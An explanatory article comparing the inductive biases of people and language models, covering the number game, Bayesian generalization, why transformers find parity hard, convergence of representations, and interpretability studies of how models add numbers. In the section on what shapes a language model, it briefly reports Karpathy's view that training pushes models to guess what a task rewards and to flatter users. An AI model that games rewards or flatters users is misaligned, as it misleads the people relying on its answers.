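# How the inductive biases of people and language models differ, and what the difference explains

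## What an inductive bias is

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. The term comes from machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples, but it applies equally well to people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fail at some tasks that most people find easy and succeed at others that experts fail at. One explanation is that language models have different inductive biases from people, and so often reach their answers in ways that no person would.

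### Why learning needs a bias

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. Someone who learns that 2, 4 and 6 belong to a group of numbers will probably guess that the group is the even numbers, but "even numbers below 50" and "every number except 5" also fit.

By the no-free-lunch theorem, if every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other on cases it has not yet seen. Suppose a concept is any way of marking each number from 1 to 100 as "in" or "out". After four examples, the other 96 numbers can still be marked in 2^96 ways, and exactly half of those ways mark any given number "in". A learner that treats them all as equally likely can do no better than chance. The forum post *A basis for pattern-matching in logical uncertainty* describes a hypothetical robot that has seen several numbers labelled "odd" and still gives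 9 a 50% chance of being odd. The post proposes making the robot treat simpler patterns as more likely from the start. That preference is an inductive bias, and real learners beat chance because their biases happen to suit the world they are in.

Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, divide such preferences into built-in biases, which come from the learner's design, and acquired biases, which come from what it has already learned. To isolate the built-in kind, they trained small neural networks from scratch on four examples. The correct answer was a for aaaaaaaaa and b for aaaabaaaa, and the other two examples were the same with the letters swapped. At least three rules fit these examples: give the middle letter, give the fifth letter, or give the rarest letter. These rules can give different answers on new strings. For abaaa, the rarest letter is b,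 while the middle and fifth letters are both a.

Wilson and Frank trained 100 networks of each design, each with different random starting values. Seventy-nine of the transformers, the design that underlies today's language models, followed the rarest-letter rule on every test string. Eighty-four of the convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, followed the fifth-letter rule. The training examples were identical, so the difference came from the designs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni had earlier concluded that transformers follow the middle-letter rule, but the middle letter in their test strings was always the rarest one too, so their experiment could not tell those two rules apart. To identify a learner's bias, a test has to include strings on which the rival rules give different answers.

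The bias a model acquires from training can differ from the one it starts with. Giving the middle letter amounts to matching the outer letters in pairs, much as a sentence nests one clause inside another, and the small transformers showed no bias toward doing this. But Wilson and Frank point out that large transformers trained on ordinary text do handle nested sentence structure.

A learner may end up with a heuristic, which is a simple rule that gives a good answer in many cases but is not a general method. A model may also end up with a learned trick, which is a computation it acquired in training that gives right answers on familiar inputs but is not the method people use or are taught. If the task in this experiment were to name the middle letter, counting letters to find the rarest would be a learned trick. It would give the right answer on all four training examples and the wrong answer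 on abaaa.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word, part of a word or a number. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of existing text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and *HyperThink* (2026) describes these "thinking traces" as typically a product of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

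A trained model can also use examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) explains it as continuing a pattern: when the prompt contains several items of the same form followed by the beginning of another, the most likely continuation completes the form. How a language model responds to a new puzzle in a prompt therefore depends on both the biases of its design and everything that training has added to them.

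### The number game

*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) used a simple game to study how people generalize. A computer program accepts some numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few numbers that the program accepts and judges which others it would accept.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Even numbers" fits, and so does "powers of two". Most people lean strongly towards the powers of two, and Tenenbaum's explanation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

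P(rule | examples) = P(examples | rule) × P(rule) ÷ P(examples)

P(rule) is the prior, the probability of the rule before we see any examples. P(examples | rule) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if the rule is true. The left side is the posterior, the probability of the rule given the examples. P(examples) is the same for every rule, so it cancels when we compare two rules.

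To get the likelihood, assume that the program draws its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. A rule with few members then gives each of them a higher probability, and n examples have a likelihood of (1/size)^n. This is the size principle. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so the calculation runs as follows:

- for "powers of two", (1/6)^4, or 1 in 1,296
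- for "even numbers", (1/50)^4, or 1 in 6,250,000

The four examples therefore favour the narrower rule by about 4,800 to 1. After the first example the ratio was only about 8 to 1, and each further example multiplied it by the same factor. Psychologists call the intuition a reaction to a suspicious coincidence, since four random picks would hardly ever all be powers of two if the program accepted every even number. Treating the examples as random picks is a simplification. The course notes *Bayesian Concept Learning*, which work through nearly the same sum, acknowledge that it is psychologically unlikely because people prefer typical examples.

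So far the priors have played no part. If a learner considers only these two rules and gives them equal priors, the chance that the program accepts 10 is about 1 in 4,800. A second learner reasons just as correctly from the same four numbers, but starts out convinced that "even numbers" is 10,000 times as probable as "powers of two". The examples favor "powers of two" by 4,800 to 1, so for this learner "even numbers" is still about twice as probable, and the chance that the program accepts 10 is roughly two in three.

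The prior also has to exclude rules that nobody would think of. "Powers of two except 32" has five members and fits all four examples, so the size principle gives it about twice the likelihood of "powers of two". People ignore it because it seems contrived, which the size principle doesn't account for. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) reports that Bigelow and Piantadosi added this rule to a later version of the model as an example of an "unnatural" concept.

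Tenenbaum's model also splits its prior between mathematical rules and intervals such as "20 to 30". Intervals capture similarity, the sense that 17 belongs with 16 because it is close. To judge a new number, the model averages over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, rather than picking one, so its answers can be graded. People's answers are graded too. In the human data that *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reproduces, people who had seen only 16 gave 64 around a 50% chance of belonging. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the other powers of two belonged, thought 24 was still possible, and nearly ruled out 23.

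### Language models play the game

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave the game to five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The human answers came from a large collection that Bigelow and Piantadosi had published, in which 606 people judged sets of one to four examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues kept the 146 sets that fit at least two of their 33 candidate rules and asked how closely each player's answers matched the narrowest rule that fit. A player sensitive to suspicious coincidences should match it better as the examples accumulate. (They count 1 as a power of two, which gives that rule seven members and would cut the 4,800 to 1 above to about 2,600 to 1.)

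People behaved as the size principle predicts, though less sharply than the Bayesian model. Given the same plain instructions as people, the language models mostly did not. They scored about as well as answering at random or always answering "yes", and they tended to answer "yes". Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o improved slightly when given three or four examples.

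Padmanabhan and colleagues then changed the prompt. One version gave the model the candidate rules by listing the properties of every number in the question, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square, a perfect cube and a power of two. With that list, GPT-4o matched the human pattern closely. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, it now strongly favoured "ends in 3" over "odd", as people do. GPT-4o could already identify such properties without the list, scoring 0.98 out of 1 when tested separately on single numbers. A prompt with two worked examples of naming a property before answering also improved its results. The weaker models gained less from either prompt, and less consistently.

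This result locates the difference between GPT-4o and people in how they come up with candidate rules. When the prompt listed the rules, the model narrowed them down much as a person would, but without the list it did not use the relevant ones. People had no such list, and coming up with a short set of sensible candidates is a large part of what an inductive bias does. The list therefore supplied some of the bias that the model's plain answers had lacked. Reasoning in steps may do something similar. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that writing out steps made models' inferences from evidence strikingly human-like but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather.

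A reasoning model made the opposite error, generalizing too little from a single example. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on all 255 example sets in the same human dataset. They asked about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged ten trials. When shown a single example, such as 15, people accepted a mixture of nearby numbers and multiples of five, while o1-mini accepted little besides 15 itself. The gap shrank with more examples, and with four, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's were.

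Bazigaran and Sohn changed the Bayesian model one part at a time to find the source of the gap. They measured how far each version's predictions were from the actual answers, on a scale where 0 means identical.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, prior split evenly between rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Split adjusted to fit each player | 0.30 | 0.49 |
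| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The best-fitting split put 90% of the prior on rules for people and 100% for o1-mini. The bottom row is more revealing. After seeing only 15, a learner that ignores priors and takes the hypothesis with the highest likelihood will choose the interval that contains only 15, since that interval gives the example a probability of 1. It will then reject every other number, which is close to what o1-mini did. A strong preference for rules could not produce this behaviour by itself, because "multiples of five" is a rule and o1-mini did not extend 15 to it. In the human column, removing the size principle surprisingly made the standard model fit slightly better. The 4,800 to 1 calculation therefore exaggerates what people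 do in this game.

Language models sometimes follow Bayes' rule in how they use evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models predicted flips of a biased coin. They often began with a skewed prior, but they revised it broadly in line with the rule when the prompt contained enough flips. Most of their remaining error came from that prior.

Newer models still disagree with people on some items. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 published experiments, including the number game. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people thought 41 likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten runs, saying that all the numbers were odd. The size principle gives some support to the human answer, because the interval from 15 to 39 excludes 41 and has 25 members, half as many as the odd numbers. Three examples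 therefore favour the interval by eight to one before priors are considered. However, only eleven people answered this item, and Wu and colleagues picked it because the disagreement was severe. The 18% is also a group average, and such an average can look cautious even when each person has settled on a single rule.

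## Why a language model's inductive biases may differ from a person's

The argument that language models generalize differently from people has four premises:

1. Inductive bias helps to decide what a learner concludes from its examples.
2. A learner's biases come from its design, from the pressures that shaped it and from what it has already learned.
3. People and language models differ greatly in all of these.
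4. Many tasks leave several workable solutions open.

If the premises hold, people and models will often settle on different solutions to the same task. Some of the models' solutions will be learned tricks that fail on problems people find easy. Others may work where human methods are too slow, or may be solutions no person would have thought to look for.

The weak point in this argument is the step from different origins to different biases. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, and both can fly. People and language models may likewise arrive at the same biases despite having little in common, especially since the models learn from text that people wrote.

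### Where human biases come from

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) attributes the character of human thought to three limits: people have little time, little computing power and no way to copy knowledge directly between brains.

People have limited time, so they have to learn from little data. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived, and even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience. People therefore depend on good inductive biases, while machines can get around the limit by collecting more data. The Go program AlphaGo had several human lifetimes of simulated play, and the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take one person about 5,000 years to speak aloud.

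People have limited computation, which pushes them to break problems into parts. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little pattern that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorize some standard sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and the method fits in a short booklet. People also cannot copy skills directly, so they rely on language and teaching, which favour methods that people can explain.

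Griffiths compares evolution to pretraining because evolution tuned the state from which each person starts to learn. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which babies seem biased towards tracking objects and inferring causes. Developmental psychologists, including Elizabeth Spelke, have argued that infants also have a rough sense of number and expect agents to pursue goals.

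The argument from limits explains why people need strong biases, but not which ones they have. It also implies that a machine under the same limits should come to resemble people. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has to act on its own with little power and a slow link to Earth.

### What shapes a language model

A transformer passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets one position in the text draw on all the earlier positions at once, giving more weight to some than to others. This makes certain computations easy. For example, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how attention with equal weights gives the fraction of earlier positions that have some property, which is close to counting them. That may be why most of Wilson and Frank's small transformers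 followed the rarest-letter rule. The fixed stack also limits how much computation a model can do on each token. It can do more only by writing more tokens, whereas a person can think longer about a harder step.

Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, can fail to find a solution that the network can represent. Altabaa and colleagues gave small transformers a list of connections between points and asked whether a particular connection was on the list. The transformers failed to learn this, although it requires only a lookup. They succeeded when the training gave them feedback on every connection instead of only on the final answer.

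Pretraining rewards correct predictions of the next token, whatever computation produces them. The forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* describes a hypothetical model that learns to predict the log files of computer programs. A person might do this by working out what the program does and running it mentally. According to the post, the model is more likely to memorize many kinds of logs and interpolate between them. Both methods can predict well, so we can't tell which one a model uses from its accuracy alone.

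The volume of text probably makes a language model more likely to memorize, because having seen a huge number of special cases reduces the need for one compact rule. But each new example can also rule out a shortcut that fit all the earlier ones, so fewer shortcuts remain available to a model trained on more varied text.

Reinforcement learning is another reason the biases may differ. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a strange method that reaches that answer gets the same reward as the textbook method.

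The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), contrasts these pressures with the ones that shaped animals. Animals evolved to survive and reproduce in a dangerous physical world, among allies and rivals. Language models are shaped by imitating human text, by reinforcement learning on chosen sets of problems and, increasingly, by tests of which version attracts the most users. Karpathy thinks this pushes models to guess what a task rewards and to flatter the user. He also thinks it makes their capabilities more jagged, meaning that success on one task predicts success on similar tasks less well than it does in people. He argues that an animal may die if it fails at a task, while a model faces no comparable consequence for miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

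Karpathy overstates this contrast, since animals survive many failures. The essay also lists pressures but doesn't measure their effects. Karpathy calls language models "ghosts" or "spirits" to distinguish them from animals, but accepts that they still derive partly from animal intelligence because they learn from what people have made.

### Simplicity depends on the machinery

One reply is that people and neural networks share the bias that matters most, a preference for simple explanations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that deep networks favour simple fits to their data and that larger networks do so more strongly. If two learners both learn the simplest rule that fits, we might expect them to learn the same one.

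A shared preference for simple rules would give people and language models the same biases only if the same rules are simple for both. A standard measure of a pattern's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount hardly matters for very long patterns, but for short ones it can change which of two rival rules counts as simpler.

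Two properties of a string of nine bits show how this happens: parity, which is whether the number of ones is even or odd, and majority, which is whether there are more ones than zeros. Someone reading from left to right can work out parity by remembering only whether the count of ones so far is even, and switching that answer at every 1. Majority requires a running count, so parity is simpler when measured by how much the reader has to remember.

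Measured by sensitivity, it is the more complex one. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. Changing any bit alters parity, so nine-bit parity has an average sensitivity of 9. For majority, a single change matters only when the vote is five to four. Of the 512 possible strings, 126 have five ones and 126 have four. In each of these 252 strings, changing any of the five bits on the winning side alters the result:

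average sensitivity of majority = 252 × 5 ÷ 512 ≈ 2.46

The gap widens as strings get longer, because parity's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length, while majority's grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the length. At 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

### Why transformers find parity hard

Attention is well suited to computing majority because it can average the bits, and majority depends only on whether that average exceeds one half. Parity also depends on the average, but is harder to compute from it. With nine bits, the answer switches every time the average moves by 1/9, and with 1,000 bits, every time it moves by 1/1,000.

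Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer can compute functions such as parity, whose output flips when any one input bit changes, but as the input grows it needs either larger weights or stronger magnification in layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. On long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights usually spoils this magnification, so the settings that compute parity are surrounded by much worse ones. To the extent that gradient descent settles in regions where small changes do little harm, it will tend to find less sensitive functions.

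Their experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and then disturbed the weights slightly. The damage grew steadily with string length for parity, but was far smaller and hardly grew for majority. They also tested inductive bias more directly. They generated random functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had them label all of the strings. The transformers filled in the answers missing from the training data in a way that made average sensitivity lower than in the original functions, and the drop was larger when there were fewer training examples.

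This bias appears to come from the model's design. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running state, learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer strings. Their way of reading resembles the left-to-right method above, which also makes parity simple.

Later results support the distinction between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that no single-layer transformer can compute parity at every length, and constructs a four-layer transformer that can. Four layers are therefore enough to represent parity, so the difficulty is in learning it.

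*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some strings on which changing any single bit leaves the answer the same. Parity has no such strings, while nine-bit majority has 260. A function chosen at random has at least one only about 63% of the time, so the theorem shows a real bias in transformers. But it is a poor guide to inputs of ordinary length, because it also rules out the function that reports the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths.

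Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, and judged sensitivity the closest to explaining the failure on parity. Their small transformers could not fit parity even at eight bits. After training on 65,536 examples, they answered between 49.7% and 59.1% of those same examples correctly, little better than guessing. On majority, some transformers trained on inputs of at most 32 bits still worked on inputs of 256 bits. However, Hahn and Rofin got dozens of runs to fit parity at 25 bits, so the training set-up also matters.

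The difficulty mostly disappears when a model can write down its steps. If it records the parity so far after each bit, each new step depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained this way stayed stable at lengths around 300. In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning enabled solved most of the tasks, including parity, at lengths up to 128.

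Architecture also does not explain everything a pretrained model does. Altabaa and colleagues tested five large language models with reasoning switched off, and all five failed at the majority task on long inputs, although small transformers trained only on that task had learned it. Something in the large models' data, tokens or training outweighed an advantage of their architecture.

None of these experiments tested people. If people saw thirty dots for an instant, most could probably tell whether red or blue was more common, but not whether the total was even. They find parity easy when they can go through the dots one by one. A reply to *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* suggests that a model producing its next token does the same sort of thing as a person making a snap judgement. If so, part of the apparent difference between people and models comes from comparing a person who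 works step by step with a model that has to answer at once.

### Human text as a source of human biases

The strongest reason to doubt that models' biases are very different from people's is that people wrote most of the models' training data. The phrase "powers of two" is common in text, while "powers of two except 32" is very rare. A model that learns to predict text could therefore acquire something like the human prior in the number game, whatever the biases of its architecture.

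Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. Their main example is meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems. Each problem has a few examples followed by a test, and training adjusts the weights so that the network will generalize better on the next problem. If the problems always sort objects by shape, the network acquires a bias towards shape, whereas sorting by colour would give the same network a bias towards colour. They suggest that pretraining on text works as a form of meta-learning, since it produces in-context learning.

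Networks trained by meta-learning can learn simple artificial languages from a few examples, as a Bayesian model with a suitable prior would. Other networks learned to combine made-up instructions and departed from the strict rules much as people do. These results show that training can give a network human-like biases without changing its architecture. They are weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because the researchers in those studies chose the practice problems with a particular bias in mind.

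Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that human and artificial inductive biases still clearly differ. They take language models' need for far more text than a child hears as evidence that the models lack human-like biases. In the number game, GPT-4o made little use of its knowledge about the numbers until a prompt listed it, which shows that a model can acquire human knowledge without the human tendency to apply it.

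### Whether different networks converge

Huh and colleagues make a broader argument for similarity. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks with different designs, data and training objectives converge on the same representation, or way of encoding inputs as lists of numbers. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Images and text are like those shadows because both are produced by the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should come to represent that world.

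Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. A preference for simplicity narrows the choice further, though this assumes that the same representations are simple for every network. The argument extends to people because brains also have to extract structure from what they sense, and Huh and colleagues cite studies that found similarities between networks and brains.

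To test the idea, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They then measured how far each item's nearest neighbours, the other items that a model encodes most similarly, overlapped between the two kinds of model. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. With ten neighbours per item, that is fewer than two in common on average. The overlap is still well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance among 1,024 items.

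*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the other evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured it. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items give higher scores to wider networks even when the two representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions to estimate the scores that unrelated data would produce, and corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. This suggests that the models' representations are becoming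 more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how close those items are.

Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, while overlapping neighbours are evidence for a weak one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that even similar internal structures would not show that networks share a model of reality.

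Overlapping neighbours are only partial evidence about inductive biases. They show that two learners encode inputs in similar ways, but not that the learners will draw the same conclusion from those inputs. A person and o1-mini might both encode 15 as close to 16 and to 20, and still disagree about whether a program that accepts 15 also accepts 20. Huh and colleagues also allow for exceptions. A system built for one narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality, and a learned trick can be such a shortcut.

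### What each side predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Where to look | If biases differ | If biases are similar |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Models fail on some problems that people find easy | People and models fail on the same problems |
| Changes that would not affect a human method | Accuracy drops sharply | Accuracy changes about as much as it does for people |
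| Computation inside the model | Methods that no person uses, such as adding numbers with trigonometry | Steps that correspond to human ones |
| Larger and better-trained models | More right answers, with no more human a method | Biases that move closer to people's |

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws a further prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If models and brains both approach the same ideal representation, larger and more capable models should match brain activity more closely.

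Both sets of predictions can be right, but for different tasks. A model should learn human biases from text most readily when people have written a lot about a task in the same form the model is given. The architecture and the training algorithm should matter more when there is little such text, or when the human method takes many steps and the model has to answer immediately.

A single failure doesn't establish that a model's biases differ from a person's, because the model may never have seen relevant examples, its tokens may hide the letters it has to count, or it may have had no room to write out its steps. A shared mistake doesn't establish that their biases are the same either, because different methods can produce the same wrong answer. In the most informative experiments, researchers give people and models the same evidence, change one of these factors at a time and, where possible,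 look inside the model to see how it reached its answer.

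## Adding numbers with learned tricks

Children learn to add numbers in columns. To add 36 and 59, they add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) to get 95. The method requires only the sums of single digits, and it works for numbers of any length. Language models can recite it because their training text contains many explanations of it. But when researchers looked inside models that answer such sums without writing out any steps, they mostly found other methods.

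### Neurons, circuits and ablation

In each layer of a transformer, a block of neurons processes the information that attention has gathered. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, that measures how well its input matches a certain pattern. It then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by that activation, to the layer's output. In the later layers, these additions raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens, and the token with the highest score is the model's most likely answer.

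A circuit is a set of neurons and attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that together perform a particular task. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the network. In ablation, they switch off one part, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts, and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace a part's activation with one recorded on a different prompt. If copying a neuron's activation from 21 + 17 into the model while it works on 226 − 68 makes 38 more probable and 158 less probable, that neuron must affect the answer. Finding information inside a network is weaker evidence that it affects the answer, because the network may hold information that it doesn't use.

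### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used these methods on four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, which answered 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions correctly with numbers up to 300. The paper's running example was 226 − 68 = 158, in which each number is a single token.

They first patched each attention head and each block of neurons in turn. Few heads mattered, and the main ones copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network worked out the answer. To check this circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured the score of the correct answer. On a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every part averaged, the circuit reached 0.96. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were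 enough for correct answers.

The researchers then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which include 226 − 68, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others followed different kinds of rule:

- the result, or one of the two numbers, leaves a particular remainder, for instance because it is even
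- the result, or one of the two numbers, has a particular digit in a particular place
- the two numbers are equal, which in subtraction favours the answer 0

A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that the neuron responded to most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules a "bag of heuristics" because they contribute independently and in no set order.

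A simplified version shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Each possible answer gets one point for every rule it satisfies. A rule for results from 150 to 180 gives a point to 31 answers. A rule for results ending in 8 gives a second point to three of them, 158, 168 and 178. Separating these three takes at least one more rule, such as one for results with a 5 in the tens place or one for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Either would put 158 ahead. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute different amounts, so the right answer can win even when some of them respond wrongly.

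This method subtracts without borrowing, which is subtraction's counterpart to carrying. The last digit of 226 − 68 depends only on the 6 and the 8, and a rough estimate of the answer's size can supply the other digits. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 8, so the last digit determines the answer once the estimate has narrowed it to ten consecutive numbers. If the estimate is a little too high, the answer may come out as 168, which has the right last digit but is ten too high.

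The 91% figure depends on categories that the researchers chose by eye, and with so many possible ranges and remainders, some matches may be loose. Ablation gives better evidence, because the rules predict which sums it should affect most. When the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. For each sum, they also found that switching off neurons whose rules applied to it reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not. In an older model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer eliminated nearly all correct answers.

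To find out why the method fails on some sums, the researchers compared 50 that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed sums had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. For example, a neuron that usually responds when the first number is even might not respond to 226, or might do little to raise the score of the answer 158. The difference in support was small, so it probably explains only some of the errors.

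Many of the rules were already present in the earliest saved copy of Pythia-6.9B examined, taken after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, and more of the final set appeared gradually. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. One plausible reason is that each rule makes correct answers a little more probable by itself, so gradient descent can add the rules one at a time, whereas carrying helps only once several steps work together.

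### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe a tidier trick learned by a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer they trained to add modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks work similarly, modulo 12.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The memorized answers and the general method both fit the training pairs perfectly, so the training data alone did not determine which the network would use. Training also penalized large weights, and without a constraint of this kind the network never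 switched to the general method. The penalty therefore acted as an inductive bias in favour of that method.

The method treats each number as an angle. The network turns a number a into the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines two numbers with a standard identity from trigonometry, and a matching one for the sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

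To score a candidate answer c, it computes:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because adding 113 to a number moves it a whole number of times around the circle, back to the same place.

One circle is not precise enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4, because it scores badly on two of the other circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the procedure to adding numbers on a clock, with several circles turning at different speeds.

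The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and that performance improved slightly when they removed all the others.

No one learns to add this way at school. But the network could not have added column by column, because it received each of the 113 numbers as a separate symbol with no digits. Its design did not fully determine its method, either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

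### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a similar method in language models trained on ordinary text. They gave three models every sum of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number roughly as a point on a helix, a curve that circles round while moving forward, like a spring. The forward part is a straight line that tracks the number's size. The circular part consists of four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 6, 36 and 96 share a position because they end in the same digit. Each point is described by nine values: the number itself, and a sine and a cosine for each circle.

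On the period-10 circle, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The period-100 circle could give the answer alone, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error could confuse them. They are easier to tell apart on the period-10 circle, where they are 36 degrees apart, and on the period-2 circle, where they are on opposite sides.

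Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because circles are more accurate than the line alone, much as people add with digits rather than with a slide rule. They also point out that decimal digits form a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. In this respect, models represent numbers somewhat as we do.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced its internal state for one of the numbers with the nine-value approximation. The approximation had most of the real state's effect, scoring 7.2 compared with 8.3 on their measure of support for the correct answer. Removing the helix from the state did about as much harm as removing the whole state. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copied the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then built the helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an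 answer.

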